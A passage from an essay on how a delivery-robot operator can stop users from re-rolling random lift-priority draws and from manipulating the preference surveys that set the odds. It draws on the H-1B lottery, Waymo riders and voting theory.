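Re-rolling benefits only users who know about it and have the patience to do it. The operator could bring the total back to 48% by lowering the chance of going first to about 40% per draw. Users who re-roll would still have a 79% chance of getting a robot that goes first, while the chance for users who never cancel would drop from 48% to 40%.

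An auditor who checks only the draws won't notice re-rolling. Users who re-roll lose 52% of their draws, like everyone else, but they cancel before the robot acts on a loss. To detect this, the auditor has to count the robots' actions in completed encounters or look for cancellations just after a losing draw.

A resident can also repeat the draw if the robot draws only when it detects someone. If she sees that the robot is going first, she can step back around the corner until it loses track of her, then approach again. Three attempts give her an 89% chance of getting the lift, and each takes a few seconds. Drawing at the start of the trip prevents this but leaves the user time to cancel.

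For most users, cancelling and reordering to re-roll the draw at a lift is hardly worth the trouble. One more attempt has a 48% chance of saving the wait for the next ride, so it saves time on average only if reordering takes less than 48% of that wait, or 29 seconds for a one-minute wait. The limit is lower if the robot often reaches the lift without meeting anyone. Re-rolling is more tempting in a building with slow lifts, or if a user has software that cancels and reorders automatically.

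### Riders and visa applicants who tried again

Some robotaxi passengers already repeat their requests. Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026) explains that people who order an eligible ride may get a driverless Waymo at the same price. They can decline it and get a human driver, but they can't insist on a Waymo. Jalopnik's *Atlanta Riders Are So Desperate To Try Waymo*, citing a Business Insider report, describes an Atlanta rider who had taken 35 Waymo trips and said that the difficulty had "turned it into a game". He cancels an average of 20 human drivers for every Waymo he gets, which would mean a chance of about 5% per request if each were an independent draw.

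People have also exploited a real lottery, which the US government holds for H-1B visas. These visas let employers hire foreign workers in specialised occupations. Until 2024 the lottery drew from registrations, so someone with five registrations had five chances. According to figures published by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, registrations for people with more than one rose from 28,125 for the 2021 fiscal year to 408,891 for 2024, or from 10% of eligible registrations to 54%. For 2024 the government selected about one eligible registration in seven. If the selections were independent, five registrations would have raised a person's chance from about 15% to 55%. Some applicants may have had several genuine job offers, but the firm thought the increase might be a sign of collusion between companies and applicants.

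DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) changed the visa lottery so that each person enters once, however many registrations employers file for them. Bloomberg Government's *Duplicate H-1B Registrations Plummet in Wake of Lottery Overhaul* (2024) reported that registrations for people with more than one fell by over 88% in the next lottery. The new rule may not be the only cause, since the immigration agency also credited its fraud investigations, according to National Law Review's *USCIS Data Shows Drop in H-1B Registrations This Year* (2024). About as many different people entered as the year before, so the change mostly removed duplicates.

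Neither case involves robots that draw lots over a contested choice, and apparently no one has documented people manipulating such a fleet. A visa also matters far more than a lift ride. The Atlanta rider is closer to the user upstairs, since he repeated an easy request many times for a modest benefit.

### Giving the same answer to the same request

The visa lottery now counts people instead of requests, and a keyed draw can do something similar at the lift. The version that lets residents check results includes the encounter number, so every new encounter gets a new result. To stop re-rolling, the company replaces that number with something that stays the same when a resident orders again, such as the delivery address. When an order arrives, the software uses a hash function to combine the lift, the address and the date with the day's secret key. The function's output looks random but is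 always the same for the same input.

A user who cancels and reorders ten times gets the same number each time. A resident who steps back doesn't get a new number either, and the robot doesn't need to know who she is. Removing the encounter number also stops the robot from choosing between two labels for the same meeting.

Websites and apps use the same method for experiments. Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein (2014), in *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments*, describe PlanOut, a programming language that Facebook uses to show different versions of a page to different visitors. PlanOut hashes the visitor's identifier together with labels for the experiment and the feature, so that a visitor sees the same button colour, for example, each time the page loads. The labels keep a visitor's assignments in different experiments independent. According to *Randomized experiments to detect and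 estimate social influence in networks* (2017), nobody has to store these assignments, because the software can recompute them. At the lift, the key must also stay secret until the day ends, or users could work out their results in advance.

The choice of facts determines whether each person gets a mix of outcomes or the same one every time. In one of Bakshy and colleagues' examples, the software hashes each viewer together with each story, so everyone sees about 5% of stories with the comment box collapsed. If it hashed the viewer alone, 5% of viewers would see every story that way. Similarly, if the key used the delivery address without the date, robots delivering to some households would always give way at the lift, and those delivering to others would always go first.

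Even if the key includes a date, someone who loses keeps losing until the period ends. Suppose the key changes once a month, and a resident meets deliveries for the same flat five times that month. She has a 48% chance of losing all five, compared with 2.5% if each encounter had a new draw. A long period removes the protection against repeated losses that makes a draw attractive. But if the period is only ten minutes, a patient user can wait for the next one and try again.

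The company also has to identify the user reliably. *People and Cookies* (Coey and Bailey, 2016) examines experiments that assign versions to cookies, the small files by which websites recognise a browser. People who clear their cookies or switch devices may get a new assignment. In the paper's simulations with Facebook data, such reassignment made advertising look only about a third as effective as it was. Delivery accounts have the same weakness, since a user with three accounts gets three draws and an 86% chance of success.

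A delivery address is harder to change, and the company already knows it. But if the draw uses the address, everyone in the household shares one result, and a user could still get another draw by sending dinner to a neighbour's flat. The record that lets the resident check the draw would also reveal which flat had ordered. The company could replace addresses with code numbers if it fixes them before the day's key exists. Including the resident in the key would intrude much more on her privacy, because the robot would have to recognise her face or phone.

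### Picking a favourable lift or hour

The operator can avoid identifying anyone by basing the draw only on the lift and the hour. Every encounter at that lift then has the same result until the hour ends, which makes the result easy to discover. A user could order a bottle of water, see whether the robot gives way, and then decide when to order dinner. Someone who can check three different hours and choose freely among them has an 86% chance of finding one in which the robot goes first, the same chance as from placing three orders under fresh draws.

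Riders in Atlanta steer the draw by choosing where and when to ride. Jalopnik reports an Uber spokesperson's advice to avoid freeways and busy periods such as nights and weekends. One rider, who lives just outside Waymo's service area, cancels rides assigned to human drivers, then walks two blocks to be picked up.

The robot could show its result at the lift, where the resident needs it, instead of in the app. Users could then no longer cancel in response to the result, but they could still infer it from a test delivery or ask a neighbour. Adding the delivery address to the key would make the neighbour's answer useless, but it would also identify households again.

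Shared results also make the share of encounters in which robots give way vary more from day to day. Suppose the 10,000 daily encounters take place at 500 busy lifts, 20 at each. If the key contains only the lift and the date, the fleet in effect makes 500 draws a day. The daily share would then usually fall between 47.5% and 56.5%, instead of between 51% and 53% with a separate draw for each encounter.

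### Making another attempt cost something

A waiting time discourages re-rolling without fixing the result for long. After a cancellation, the company could refuse new orders from the same address for ten minutes. Even one minute would deter users who only want dinner sooner, because another attempt saves them 29 seconds on average. However, someone who cancels because they chose the wrong dish would also have to wait. To discourage residents from re-rolling, the robot could keep its result for two minutes after losing sight of someone. It wouldn't need to recognise anybody, but the next person to arrive within that time would get the same result.

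A cancellation fee deters a user from re-rolling only if it exceeds 48% of what skipping the wait is worth to them. A fee of 50 cents would deter someone who values skipping the wait at up to about one euro. Users who are richer or in more of a hurry would pay and try again, so money would partly decide who gets priority at the lift. The company would also earn money from re-rolling and have less reason to stop it. A waiting time seems fairer, since users can't pay to shorten it.

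### Steering turns and fixed robots

The table shows how often a robot goes first for a user who makes up to three requests in quick succession.

| Method | Robot goes first within three requests |
|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 86% |
| Keyed draw using lift, address and date | 48% |
| Alternation, each request uses a turn | 100% |
| Alternation, only a completed encounter uses a turn | 48% |
| Fixed assignment, one robot in the building | Either 0% or 100% |
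| Fixed assignment, many robots in the building | About 86% |

Alternation is the easiest method to steer if a cancelled request uses up a turn. In an evenly mixed cycle of 25, the robot never gives way more than twice in a row, so a user who keeps cancelling and requesting again will succeed by the third request. The operator can prevent this by moving to the next turn only when the robot or the resident has boarded. A user who knows the robot will give way on the next turn can then only wait for somebody else to use that turn. Waiting changes who wins, but the robot still gives way in 13 of every 25 encounters.

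An operator can stop users from repeating a random draw by keeping each result in force at a lift until the robot uses it in an encounter. The robot doesn't have to identify anyone, and cancelling no longer changes the odds. But if a building has several lifts, users who know the results can avoid the lifts where the robot would give way, leaving those results unused.

Under fixed assignment, users in a building with one robot can't steer the draw, because the same robot comes every time. In a hospital with 25 robots, staff could cancel requests until they got one of the 12 that always go first, much as riders in Atlanta cancel until they get a Waymo.

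### False answers in the survey

Users who can't influence the draw may try to change its odds by answering the survey dishonestly. With two options, lying doesn't help them under a proportional lottery. Each of the 1,000 answers accounts for a tenth of a percentage point of the odds, or about ten decisions a day, and a false answer gives those ten decisions to the side the respondent opposes. Under majority rule, an answer matters only when the vote is otherwise almost tied, and a false one can then only help the opposing side.

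An honest answer may not serve someone who wants a mixture of the two outcomes. If she expects 80% of respondents to favour giving way but would prefer even odds, she can bring the odds closer to even by answering "go first", whatever she thinks about a single encounter. The usual proofs that honesty is the best strategy don't cover her case, because they assume that people judge a lottery by its average value to them. On that assumption, a mixture of two outcomes is never better than the preferred outcome alone.

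Surveys with three or more options are harder to protect. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proves that any rule that turns voters' rankings into probabilities and never rewards a false ranking must be a random mixture of rules that are each either unilateral or duple. A unilateral rule sets the odds from one voter's ballot and ignores the others, while a duple rule can only choose between two fixed options. Random dictatorship, which follows the first choice on one randomly drawn ballot, is a mixture of unilateral rules. Drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple rules.

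When the survey has only two options, every rule is duple, so the theorem doesn't exclude any of them. No one can gain by answering dishonestly as long as an extra answer for an option never lowers its chance of being chosen. Majority rule and the proportional lottery both meet this condition.

Both lotteries can produce bad choices when there are four options, as in the Open Roboethics initiative's survey. If majorities rank the four behaviours in a consistent order, drawing two and holding a vote between them would select the top behaviour half the time, the second a third of the time, the third a sixth of the time and the last never. The robot might tell a resident to get out of the lift because the only other behaviour drawn was doing nothing, even if every respondent preferred asking whether she was in a hurry.

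Drawing a single ballot avoids that mistake but can rule out a compromise everyone would prefer. If half the respondents most want the robot to yield and half most want it to demand the lift, it will never ask the resident anything, even if everyone considers asking nearly as good as their first choice. They might all prefer a robot that always asked to an even chance of getting their favourite behaviour or the one they like least. Gibbard shows that with three or more options, a rule must make one voter a dictator if nobody can gain by giving a false ranking and the rule never produces a result that everyone likes less than some alternative. He calls the ballot and pair lotteries "unattractive".

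*The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) finds that, among rules that reward honesty, drawing a ballot is best for selecting options that many people rank first, while a majority vote between two randomly drawn options is best for avoiding those that many rank last.

Asking people how strongly they feel gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose respondents rate the question from −10 (always go first) to +10 (always give way), and the fleet follows the side the average favours. If 520 people honestly answer +3 and 480 honestly answer −3, the average is slightly above zero and the robots give way. Just 18 members of the minority can reverse the result by answering −10 instead. The majority then has a reason to exaggerate too, and once everyone gives an extreme answer, the result is the same as a majority vote.

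Limiting everyone to the same total strength doesn't solve this when the survey covers several features, such as the urgency of a delivery and the weight of someone's shopping. Feffer and colleagues already impose that limit in their model, where each group's weights form an arrow of fixed length. People can still exaggerate by changing the arrow's direction. A minority with a share α of the population can pull the average away from the arrow that the majority reports by as much as

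arcsin(α/(1 − α))

This is about 14 degrees for a minority of 20% and about 67 degrees for a minority of 48%. When the reports are stable and the majority wins every disputed case, it wins by misreporting its own weights by the same angle in the opposite direction. The survey would then poorly reflect what either group believes. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that the groups don't need to conspire, because individuals only need to know which way the average points and how large each group is.

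### Flooding the survey

None of these rules works if one person can submit many answers. In the lift example, 41 fake answers for going first would change the vote from 520 against 480 to 520 against 521. Under majority rule, that would reverse all 10,000 decisions a day. With the ratings of +3 and −3, 13 fake answers of −10 would be enough to reverse them.

The proportional lottery limits the damage more than the other two rules. The same 41 fake answers would raise the chance of going first by about two percentage points, and raising it to 60% would take 300. But every fake answer has some effect under a lottery, whereas 40 would only produce a tie under majority rule.

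An open online form is easy to flood with answers, and a delivery company's customers are more likely to do so if they learn that their answers will set the odds at the lift. The operator can make flooding much harder by selecting respondents at random from a list of residents and accepting one answer from each.
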